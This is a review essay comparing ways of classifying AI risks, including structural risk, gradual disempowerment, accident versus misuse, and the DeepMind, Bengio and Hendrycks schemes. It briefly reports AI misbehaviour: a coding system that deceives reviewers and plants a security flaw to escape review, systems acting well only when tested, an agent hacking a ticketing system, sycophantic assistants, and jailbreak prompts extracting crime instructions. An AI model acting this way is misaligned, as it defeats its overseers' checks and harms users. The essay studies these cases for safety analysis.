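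Culture could change in a similar way. People now create most of the stories, arguments and fashions that other people take up. As AI produces more of this material, ideas could spread because AI systems are good at producing or promoting them, whether or not the ideas benefit people. Some systems might exploit people's weaknesses to hold their attention. In politics, AI could administer the state efficiently while citizens have no real part in it. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less to fear from their discontent.

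*Position* (Kulveit, 2025), a version of the argument written for a machine-learning conference, describes why a democratic state might become less likely to step in if the economy began to fail its citizens. Economic power influences politics and culture, and cultural change in turn affects what people buy and how they vote. Companies that rely on AI could use their wealth to lobby against regulation, and AI-generated media could persuade voters that regulation is unnecessary. Most people might no longer be able to reverse the process by the time they wanted to.

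This fully meets the definition of a structural risk. An employer who refused to replace her staff might lose business to a competitor who replaced hers, as the careful firm does in the invented example. A minister who insisted on human officials might leave his country with a slower and more expensive government than its rivals had. Neither could stop the process alone, and everyone who went along with it would have a sensible reason.

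The main objection is that people would keep control if their AI systems served them faithfully. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily a loss, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might manage their affairs better. It might even increase their effective control, as a good lawyer can for a client. The critique also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerged. Its guess is that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is perhaps a tenth as likely as a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a disaster.

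*Also very rough response*, a defence of the paper, answers that an institution's AI systems would serve the institution and not the people nominally in charge of it. A company's system might pursue growth, and a ministry's system might protect the ministry, even if the shareholders or citizens wanted something else. Formal authority would give those people little control, just as the King does not decide many of the things the British government does in his name. People also might not choose the AI systems that were best for them, since even the very rich, who can afford any adviser, sometimes adopt ideas that harm them.

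The reply identifies a real gap in the objection, because an AI that serves its owner faithfully may not serve everyone the owner affects. A clerk's AI adviser might warn her that people like her were losing influence, but she could do little about it unless many others acted too. The comparison with the King is less convincing. It shows that an office can become ceremonial, but British monarchs lost their power to other people, who had their own interests and could organise to defend them. It doesn't show that institutions would keep running against the wishes of every person in them.

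Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people would probably fight back. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by its own momentum while society merely adjusted. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the strikes, political movements and changes of opinion that could slow or reverse it. People also react to what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise act while they still have power, and employers and governments would have to respond.

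If Jedlička is right, a slow, unopposed decline is less likely, because it would require millions of people to accept large losses for years. But he thinks accounts of gradual decline underestimate the chance of major social conflict, and that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the approach of advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives.

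## Objections to treating the three as separate categories

Incentives played a part in many of the cases described so far, including some that look like ordinary accidents or crimes, so structural risk is hard to separate from accident and misuse. Krueger doubts that even the older division between accident and misuse describes how AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Structure as a perspective

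Clarke and Whittlestone repeatedly got confused about where structural risk ended, for instance when a developer has an incentive to skimp on safety mechanisms. They then came to regard structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk.

They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

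An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a disaster requires both a careless release of a dangerous model and a criminal who then uses it. Competition makes the chance of a careless release 50 per cent, and the chance that a criminal then causes the disaster is 20 per cent. The risk is:

0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent

A rule that ended the race might cut the chance of a careless release to 10 per cent, which would leave a risk of 2 per cent. Better policing might instead cut the criminal's chance to 5 per cent, which would leave a risk of 2.5 per cent. The rule would remove 80 per cent of the original risk and the policing 75 per cent. These figures add up to 155 per cent, so they cannot be the "structural" and "misuse" shares of the risk, but they still help a government choose between the two measures. Doing both would leave a risk of only 0.5 per cent.

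Clarke and Whittlestone accept that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, though the category would have vague boundaries. They also describe two groups of risks from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article that a structural perspective helps to explain, but neither group is separate from accidents and misuse.

Some AI risks have structural causes. The Uber crash is an example, though it was also an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. Researchers may also publish a language model because publication improves their reputation or because a publisher requires it. If someone then uses the model to produce misinformation, the harm is misuse with a structural cause. Companies and armed forces may gradually hand control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. This need not involve malice or incompetence,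 so it is neither misuse nor an accident.

The other group consists of risks that do not look like AI risks, because the last step before the harm need not involve AI. Examples include the growth of monopolies and a nuclear war brought on by better surveillance. Some risks in this group involve malice. AI might speed up biotechnology research, for instance, and a terrorist might use the results. Misinformation that is easy to produce might also make people distrust whatever they read, making it harder for a government to coordinate its response to a crisis. Clarke and Whittlestone think something similar plausibly happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, when a lack of sources that both American parties trusted may have made people more reluctant to accept vaccines and masks.

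Misinformation from language models appears in one group because researchers' incentives put the models into circulation, and in the other because it makes later crises worse. This overlap is no problem if the groups are only ways of looking at a risk, but it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to count the risks in each.

Clarke later doubted even this much sorting, writing in the comments on the post that the distinctions mostly introduced confusing abstraction. He argued that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often "a complicated mixture of all three." One could classify each case by the cause mostly responsible, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

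### Krueger's case against "accident" and "misuse"

Krueger recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good introduction, but he opened his own by claiming that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Clarke and Whittlestone had said that proportions of this kind make no sense. But his claim is easy to restate in their terms, as the view that incentives are an important cause of most of the ways AI might destroy humanity.

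Krueger argues that "accident" and "misuse" can both be the wrong word for harm from AI. People who burn coal get most of the benefit themselves, while everyone shares the damage from global warming, which they did not set out to cause. Krueger expects developers to treat the risks of AI in the same way unless governments regulate them. He thinks calling the resulting harm an "accident" would excuse people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. "Misuse" would wrongly suggest that somebody meant to do evil and got the result they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but in Krueger's view most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He later added that he mainly objected to treating every risk as one or the other.

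Krueger's argument is much weaker for lesser harms. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice to rob her father intends the harm, so "misuse" describes it well. When the commenter Evan Murphy defended the term for people who do unsavoury things with an obedient AI system, Krueger partly agreed. But he wanted to concentrate on extinction, because arguments about unsavoury uses easily become political and make it harder for people to cooperate.

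Several commenters thought he had misunderstood the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which he took to be the normal meaning in engineering. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety paper, mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Byrnes added that the commission President Carter set up on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant blamed many people in its report.

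Research on disasters supports their account of how engineers think. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, safety researchers have moved beyond older models that treated failures as random, and now look for the causes of risk in how a system is built and organised. Someone with this training can call an event an accident and still ask which manager allowed it to happen. Olivier Coutu pointed out, however, that people in road safety are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Shah also conceded that "accident" can sound blameless when the subject is not a released product.

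Krueger replied that, whatever "accident" could mean, people who write about AI often treat accidents as unforeseeable. Neither side had more than a few examples of usage as evidence. Byrnes had never understood the word that way, but offered to add a few clarifying words in future, which would resolve most of this part of the dispute.

Byrnes and Bensinger still wanted some way to separate disasters that an AI system's makers intended from those they did not. Krueger thought "unintentional" would usually serve better than "accident", but he doubted that the distinction was as firm as it looked. Byrnes's question about what "the people who turned it on" wanted assumes that there is one system and one group of people who turned it on. If many companies' systems interact and cause a disaster together, no such group exists. Byrnes considered the unclear cases marginal. He saw the central danger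 as a single system that seeks power and kills everyone, which its makers plainly would not have intended. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which disasters are likely.

A different objection, from Shah, is that "structural" can excuse people more than "accident" does. To him, the word suggested that the structure was at fault and that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that if people talked only of accidents, they would conclude that developers just needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful. Both effects seem likely. Describing the pressure on a company helps explain why it cut corners, but its lawyers can use the same explanation in its defence.

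### A ladder of fault

Criminal law has names for the cases between a deliberate killing and a blameless accident. Krueger's post included a slide about them, and a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed five levels:

- intent
- oblique intent, which means causing harm as a known side effect
- recklessness, which means taking a known chance of harm
- negligence, which means missing a chance of harm that one should have known about
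- accident, which nobody could have expected the person to foresee

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes a similar hierarchy in English and American law and warns that the terms vary between countries. The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have adapted, has four levels, called "purposely", "knowingly", "recklessly" and "negligently". New Hampshire's statute on the *General Requirements of Culpability* enacts the same four in very similar words.

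A single decision can fall on any level, depending on the developer's state of mind. Suppose that a company releases software to run the heating in blocks of flats. On the coldest night of the winter the software shuts down the boilers, and several elderly tenants die. The software, the release date and the deaths are the same in every row of the table:

| Level | What the developer knew at release | Term in the *Model Penal Code* |
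|---|---|---|
| Intent | The software would shut down the boilers in a hard frost, and the developer wanted tenants to die | Purposely |
| Oblique intent | The software would do this and deaths were practically certain, but the developer only wanted its fee | Knowingly |
| Recklessness | The software had failed one cold-weather test in five, and the developer released it anyway to meet a deadline | Recklessly |
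| Negligence | Nothing, because the developer had skipped the cold-weather tests that any competent maker would run | Negligently |
| Blameless accident | Nothing, although the developer had tested thoroughly, and no reasonable maker would have found the fault | None |

Changes in knowledge explain most of the table, but intent also requires a different aim, and negligence differs from a blameless accident in what the developer should have known.

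Only the developer who wanted tenants to die fits Krueger's description of misuse. The other four cases are all accidents by Byrnes's test, since nobody wanted the deaths, yet few people would treat the developer who ignored failed tests like the one who tested thoroughly. This supports Krueger's complaint that "accident" and "misuse" leave out a lot, but Byrnes's line could still be in the right place, because the law also treats deliberate killing separately.

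The five levels simplify the law in ways that matter for AI. Under the Code, a person causes a known side effect "knowingly" only if they are aware that it is practically certain. English law has a similar test, under which a jury may infer that a defendant intended a death only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Ashton gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. An English jury may find that he intended their deaths, whereas under the Code he caused them knowingly but not "intentionally". Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" covered effects that people merely predict, and the answer differs between these two bodies of law.

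Taking a known risk is not always reckless either. Under the Code, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A car maker knows that some of its customers will crash, but selling cars is not reckless for that reason alone. The severity of the harm also matters. Ashton points out that a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is very different from a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

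Ashton also notes that small chances add up when a machine repeats an action many times. If each use of a system has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing an injury, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 uses is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent

A developer who knew these figures would be taking a small risk with each customer but could be almost certain of injuring someone. It is less clear whether a court would call this recklessness or knowledge.

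Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence" in discussions of catastrophes from misaligned AI. Bensinger objected that researchers would notice they did not feel reckless at work and decide that the warning was not about them. He wanted them to think about the AI system instead of their own feelings. The heating example supports him to some extent, because an engineer would have to correct the same defect in every row. Knowing how much the company was at fault would help a court decide how to treat it, but would not help the engineer find the defect.

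The table also has no row for structural pressure. Suppose the reckless developer had a competitor about to release its own heating software. That would help explain the developer's decision, but the Code's standard is a law-abiding person in the developer's situation, not a typical competitor. Someone under pressure can therefore still be at fault, which partly answers Shah's worry about the word "structural".

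This reply is weaker if nobody knows enough to be at fault. One employee may know about the failed tests and another about the imminent release, without either knowing both. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may be predisposed to drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice", but through dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. On this view, a company can complete every safety check and still drift, because the drift operates through those checks. If so, there may be no guilty employee to find. But a company that has been warned about such drift and does nothing to detect it has a weaker claim to be blameless.

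### Critch and Russell's six types

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* sorts harms to whole societies by accountability. They adapted a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis, in which engineers work through a series of questions whose answers cover every possibility. Critch and Russell first ask whether one unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If so, they ask whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm and whether they were acting for a state. The answers lead to six types:

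- Diffusion of responsibility: no single group is accountable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes.
- Bigger than expected: the creators expected no major effect. In one invented story, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred start using its arguments.
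- Worse than expected: the creators expected a large effect but no substantial risk. An email assistant, for example, learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and a large part of the population gradually becomes anxious and distrustful.
- Wilful indifference: the creators expect harm but allow it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
- Criminal weaponisation: criminals create AI to do harm.
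- State weaponisation: a state does so, in war or law enforcement.

Wilful indifference covers much of what Krueger said was missing, since it includes people who foresee harm without wanting it. Critch and Russell illustrate it with an imaginary technology company, X-corp. Its automated testing system finds that the company gains users when existing users create problems for one another that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the products benefit people, but the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy. One of these employees arranges an outside audit. The auditors cannot make sense of the testing system and find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, so X-corp continues to harm its users.

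It is uncertain how much X-corp's managers expected. They had heard the complaints, but the audit let them say that nobody had proved anything. Ashton notes that criminal courts faced with similar excuses sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes otherwise. Critch and Russell ask only whether the creators expected a substantial risk, which gives managers a reason to avoid finding out.

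The taxonomy is also less precise than the legal levels about harm that nobody expected. A developer who skipped the obvious tests and one who ran them all could both be classed under "worse than expected", because none of the taxonomy's questions is about what the creators should have known. It does distinguish effects that are worse than the designer expected from effects that are no worse but involve far more people. An example of the second is a program that harmlessly persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, when a million copies could persuade a million people to go there at once.

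Critch and Russell claim that their questions cover every case, but admit that this alone would not make them useful. An arbitrary way of sorting harms could also cover every case. A more serious problem is that the questions are about an AI system's creators, while other people often decide how to use it. When someone converts a delivery drone to carry explosives, Critch and Russell treat this as criminal weaponisation. But the drone's creators only wanted to deliver parcels, so classifying the case by their intentions would place it elsewhere, perhaps under "bigger than expected", which includes the unexpected repurposing of a prototype.

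Their first story about diffuse responsibility raises a similar problem. Scientists release an algorithm that makes predictions about people, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of them cannot find work and turn to theft. Police arrest more of the unemployed, and training on those arrests reinforces the algorithm's predictions. No single employer or police force caused this cycle, but the scientists who built the algorithm could be the unified group in the first question. The story belongs under diffusion of responsibility only if the many users matter more than the few creators.

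### Kilian's three kinds of structural risk

Critch and Russell put harms for which no single group is accountable into one type. Kilian divides structural risks further by where the chain of causes begins. He based his groups on Clarke and Whittlestone's two and added a third.

Kilian uses the term "antecedent structural causes" for pressures or habits that exist before the dangerous AI system does. For instance, competition may lead a company to release a model before testing it properly. He also includes the custom among programmers of publishing their work freely, which has greatly benefited software but can give a criminal group a powerful new model on the same day as everyone else.

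Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Many believe it has made politics more extreme by gradually changing what users want to see. Another example is a drug discovery system that people repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. Such a system changes what many people can do by lowering the skill an attacker needs.

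Kilian's third kind, deleterious feedback loops, covers causes that strengthen each other. Companies hurry to release AI because their competitors do, and governments that fear foreign rivals invest more in AI, which makes the competition fiercer. Kilian sees such a loop between the United States and China. He argues that American restrictions on advanced chips created a black market for the chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own, while distrust on both sides encouraged further risk-taking.

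The structural category is useful because it directs attention to what happens after an intervention. A government that restricts chip exports may slow a rival this year but give that rival a reason to become self-sufficient later. This effect would be easy to miss in a list of separate accidents and attacks.

The three kinds of risk are hard to keep apart. Kilian calls classifying them a "chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others, and he writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops. A race between companies can count as a structural cause or as a loop, depending on when the account begins. Some of his examples are also plainly misuse, such as using AI to design a biological weapon.

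Kilian concedes that structural risks may be easier to understand as a perspective than as a separate category, as Clarke and Whittlestone had argued. He still proposes to measure the forces behind them with an index of how fast AI is spreading, how widely companies and armed forces have adopted it, what policies govern it and how much people depend on it. He does not claim that the index would measure any particular risk.

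## The case for sorting risks by what would reduce them

Disputes about intent and structure mostly concern what caused a harm, but people who have to prevent harm may care more about which precautions would work. Shah and colleagues sorted risks on this basis in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence. They did not use "cyberattacks" as a category, because a criminal might order an attack or an AI system might launch one that nobody wanted, and preventing each takes different measures.

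### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk and name what mainly drives each:

- Misuse: the driver is a hostile user who turns an AI system to harm against its developer's intent, such as a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with its help.
- Misalignment: an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Here the system itself is the adversary. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong.
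- Mistakes: an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. The driver is the complexity of the real world. A system that runs a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause a power cut.
- Structural risks: changing one person or one system would not have prevented the harm. The drivers include incentives and culture. People might, for instance, gradually hand political and economic responsibilities to AI until they lose control.

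Mistakes and structural risks both lack an adversary, so Shah and colleagues separate them by how quickly they develop. A mistake happens too quickly for the society around the system to change much. A structural risk develops slowly enough that people could, in principle, counteract it. For example, the surveillance that exposed the missiles would have taken years to build, even though the nuclear crisis may leave a president only minutes to decide.

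In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an episode of Filan's podcast, Albanie, one of the co-authors, said that the scheme's main benefit was to organise precautions. For example, a company can look into a customer's history before trusting them with a powerful model, but it has no comparable outside record for a misaligned system.

Filan pointed out that misuse can also be misalignment, as when a hacker persuades a system to do something it knows its developer forbids. He also raised the case of a misaligned AI system that misuses another by enlisting its help in doing harm. Albanie agreed that the areas overlap and leave gaps, as the paper had warned. Shah and colleagues advise developers to combine the precautions from every area that a case involves.

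Overlap between categories does little harm, since a developer can take the precautions for both, but gaps are more serious. Albanie said that the approach does not explicitly deal with harm to which many actors each contribute a part, perhaps using several companies' models. Each company might then see only requests that looked harmless.

### How accidents divide in two

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the Google DeepMind paper, describes an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take other people's seats. This is an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because the user only wanted tickets, but the announcement gives it as an example of misalignment. Confusingly, the announcement also uses "accidents" for the third area, which the paper calls "mistakes".

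The difference between misalignment and mistakes depends on what an AI system can be said to know. Shah and colleagues use a broad test, under which a system is misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, a system that jokes about death has made a mistake if nobody told it that the user is at a funeral.

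The cleaning robot that breaks a vase could belong in either area. If it did not detect the vase, it made a mistake, and better sensors would help. If it detected the vase and knocked it over because its reward did not account for vases, it was misaligned, and better sensors would make no difference. The robot that makes messes to clean them up is also misaligned, and a cleverer version might find more ways to do the same thing.

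The best reason for dividing the old accident class into mistakes and misalignment is that they need different remedies. Shah and colleagues think that making AI systems more capable is a major part of reducing mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. But greater capability can make misalignment more dangerous, because a system that plans well can pursue the wrong goal more effectively and is harder to supervise. A company that spent its whole accident budget on capability could therefore reduce mistakes while increasing the risk from misalignment.

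The other precautions against mistakes come from ordinary engineering. Developers can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the leaders of the United States and China have affirmed people should control. They can use a "shield" to check a system's actions before they are carried out, as engineers have done with a system that cools data centres. They can also introduce a system in stages, as companies have with self-driving cars.

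Shah and colleagues first try to prevent misalignment by training the system to have the right goals. In case that fails, they borrow from computer security and treat the system like an employee who might be disloyal. They limit what it can access, record what it does and watch for unusual behaviour. Ordinary testing is not enough, because a system that knows it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over.

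Shah and colleagues describe a system that writes software and earns a reward for every change the company adopts. It acquires the goal of getting its changes adopted rather than writing good code. At first it takes shortcuts that its reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and supervise it less, it inserts a security flaw that later lets it release code without review. Shah and colleagues were most concerned about this kind of deception, although in 2025 they had not yet seen training produce such a long-range unintended goal.

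Their definition of misalignment also covers systems that don't act like adversaries. One example is a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because part of the model responds to the applicants' protected status. Another is an assistant that praises or criticises an argument according to what the user thinks of it. Neither system hides anything or resists correction, and a bank could find the first problem by comparing approval rates. Whether a system evades checks may matter more for choosing precautions than whether it "knows" something in this broad sense.

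It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Suppose two AI systems each burn out a transmission line. One failed to detect that the line was weak, while the other detected it but had learned to meet demand whatever the consequences. The power cuts would look the same. If the systems' records did not show the difference, investigators would have to examine how each system reached its decision, and Shah and colleagues describe research into the inner workings of AI as "still quite nascent". This is a bigger problem for investigators than for developers, who can guard against both kinds of failure.

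### What Google DeepMind left out

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to misuse and misalignment, and to harms that would be significant for humanity as a whole. A self-driving car crash does not qualify, since cars with human drivers also kill people regularly. They leave out mistakes because standard safety engineering has already made it extremely unlikely that human error would cause harm on this scale. They acknowledge that this is partly because their threshold for harm is so high.

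They also name two settings in which a mistake might still be disastrous. An AI system doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without realising it, and armed forces might use AI despite the risks because they are competing with one another. The second exception weakens the case for leaving mistakes out, because it depends on a structural pressure, which the plan also leaves out. Good engineering offers little reassurance if an army might skip tests for fear that its rival will.

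Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for practical reasons, since these risks often need separate responses that a developer can't provide alone. They also give a political reason, which is that people may disagree about what would count as a solution, so a laboratory can't settle the matter on its own. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, a population that relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, and attacks that the attackers can easily deny. They also include the possibility that AI systems are conscious and people mistreat them. This does not obviously fit their own definition, since a company that mistreated a conscious system could simply stop.

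These examples have no common remedy, so the fourth area doesn't follow the scheme's principle of sorting risks by what would reduce them. It shows what a company's plan doesn't cover, but is little help to a government deciding where to start.

The work on misalignment could still help governments. If developers learn to train AI systems to meet almost any target, regulators could impose requirements that are hard to define exactly. Shah and colleagues consider governance at least as important as technical work, because an attacker blocked by one developer can switch to another with weaker safeguards.

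### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), writing for governments, sorted risks by how the harm arises. Their categories are malicious use; malfunctions, in which AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment. The EU AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so an engineered pathogen could be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use in their classification.

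Bengio and colleagues use "malfunctions" to cover both reliability problems, such as invented information or faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Shah and colleagues would class many reliability problems as mistakes and at least the deliberate cases of loss of control as misalignment. The shared heading matters less because Bengio and colleagues give each subject its own chapter. They also report that models, unlike faulty equipment such as a boiler, now more often distinguish tests from real use.

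Like Shah and colleagues, they warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, their chapter on manipulation is classed under malicious use but also discusses people who become dependent on AI companions even though nobody intended to harm them.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, had six chapters on systemic risks: the labour market, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. The 2026 edition has two. One covers the labour market, and the other covers human autonomy, including the danger that people who rely on AI will think less critically and trust its output too readily. Bias had its own chapter under malfunctions in 2025 but doesn't in 2026.

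The later edition covers fewer risks under nearly the same definition of "systemic". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, quotes that edition as linking these risks to "widespread deployment of general-purpose AI".

Bengio and colleagues say that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to concentrate on the most uncertain questions and to complement broader assessments, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. They give bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope leaves out. Market concentration is not among these examples, although monopoly was one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original examples of a structural risk.

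Neither edition has a systemic-risk chapter on races between companies or states. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before safety, but they present this as an obstacle to managing risks rather than a risk in itself. "Systemic" therefore does not mean the same as "structural". For example, two armies could race to build AI weapons long before AI was in wide use.

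### Four causes and seven dimensions

Races have a category of their own in the scheme of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They divide catastrophic risks among four sources, each with a different kind of cause:

- Malicious use has an intentional cause. They suggest better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.
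- An AI race has an environmental or structural cause. They suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.
- Organisational risks have an accidental cause. They suggest audits, several layers of defence and strong information security.
- Rogue AIs, which people fail to control, have an internal cause. They suggest technical research.

The organisational category covers failings within companies that Google DeepMind's scheme divides or misses. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI companies with the organisations behind the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and warn that a company might neglect safety research or suppress employees' concerns. The Uber crash fits this description well. The car's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg was a mistake in Google DeepMind's sense, but Uber's weak safety culture was not a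 mistake by an AI system. That culture was not clearly a structural risk either, because Uber could reform itself.

Model theft is another risk that the two groups classify differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an organisational risk, because a careless company let it happen, whereas Shah and colleagues cover it under misuse, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it to do harm. Both classifications lead to better security, so the choice of category hardly affects the remedy here.

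In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin proposes to describe each risk by several properties instead of putting it in a single class. Psychiatrists have taken a similar approach to diagnoses that do not fit neatly into separate categories. There are seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone intends the harm
- competency: whether the AI system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
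- entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both
- polarity: whether one agent or many cause it
- linearity: whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascading failures
- reach: whether it mainly affects those involved in the activity or spreads to outsiders
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Entity has three possible values and the other six dimensions have two each, which gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations. Chin attaches precautions to the individual values, such as customer checks for intentional harm and methods that examine a whole system instead of its separate parts for harm with a non-linear path. A risk that is both intentional and non-linear would need both precautions.

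The method avoids forcing a choice between "misuse" and "structural", but it still requires judgement. Chin scores chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as having an internalised reach, meaning that they mainly affect those directly involved. That is hard to accept for a pandemic, which would mostly kill people who were not directly involved. The paper is also inconsistent about gradual loss of control, whose order is variable in the text but first-order in the summary. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and does not estimate how likely or severe the risks are.

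### Five cases compared

The table classifies five cases under the four schemes. "Probably" marks a classification inferred from a scheme's definitions or general description because the source does not classify the case. The last column gives only some of the seven dimensions.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to engineer a pathogen | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Intentional, human, single-agent, linear |
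| An AI system unknowingly overloads a power grid | Mistake | Probably malfunction (reliability) | Probably organisational risk | Probably unintentional, AI, single-agent |
| An AI system deceives its developers to escape control | Misalignment | Malfunction (loss of control) | Rogue AI | Intent variable, AI, single-agent, linear |
| States race to build AI and go to war | Probably structural risk | No chapter of its own | AI race | Unintentional, non-linear, second-order |
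| Employers replace workers and mass unemployment follows | Probably structural risk | Systemic risk (labour market) | AI race | Unintentional, multi-agent, non-linear, as part of gradual loss of control |

The schemes classify the pathogen case, which has an obvious culprit, in the same way. But other people may share responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that publishes a biological AI model hoping to save lives, and someone else uses it to make a weapon. They discuss the team's recklessness under malicious use, and restricting access to the model would address both the recklessness and the misuse.

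Only Bengio and colleagues' scheme puts the grid failure and the deceptive system under the same heading, "malfunctions". A minister who read only that heading might pay for reliability tests and think they covered both. If the grid failure spread across a country because one burnt-out line overloaded the next, Chin's method would probably describe its path as non-linear, although the original error was the same.

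The schemes differ most over the arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their four main sources of risk, while Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan. Chin treats war as a second-order effect of competition over AI and looks for remedies mainly in relations between states rather than the design of AI systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recount an episode from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that complicates the idea of structural risk. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to wait. Because one person prevented the launch, the episode seems to fail Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. But Arkhipov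 was on board by luck, and other submarines in the area had nobody in his position. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that automated warfare could escalate before anyone can intervene.

The category assigned to unemployment can suggest a remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under the AI race, since competition gives companies a reason to automate, which suggests that slowing the race would help. Bengio and colleagues place it under widespread deployment, which would remain a concern even without a race if employers found software cheaper than clerks. Chin doubts that much can be done early in the process, because people want the same general capabilities that displace workers. Chin looks instead to how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

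## Whether real incidents fit the categories

Writers who defend or attack the division often use imaginary cases, where they can specify who intended the harm and what information the system had. Reports of real incidents often leave out both. The largest collection of these reports is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has gathered reports of harm and near misses, mostly from journalists, since November 2020. By October 2025 it covered more than 1,200 incidents.

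### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the database to study how AI leads to harm. Her employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already analysed more than 200 incidents in detail, but had not chosen them at random. She found six recurring mechanisms in these cases, three intentional and three unintentional, and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

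| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds a system to do harm | "Nudify" apps make fake sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system (intentional) | An attacker interferes with how a system behaves | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT to explain how to commit crimes |
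| AI failure (unintentional) | A system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | A program in Arkansas miscalculated the hours of home care due to more than 19 per cent of the disabled people it assessed |
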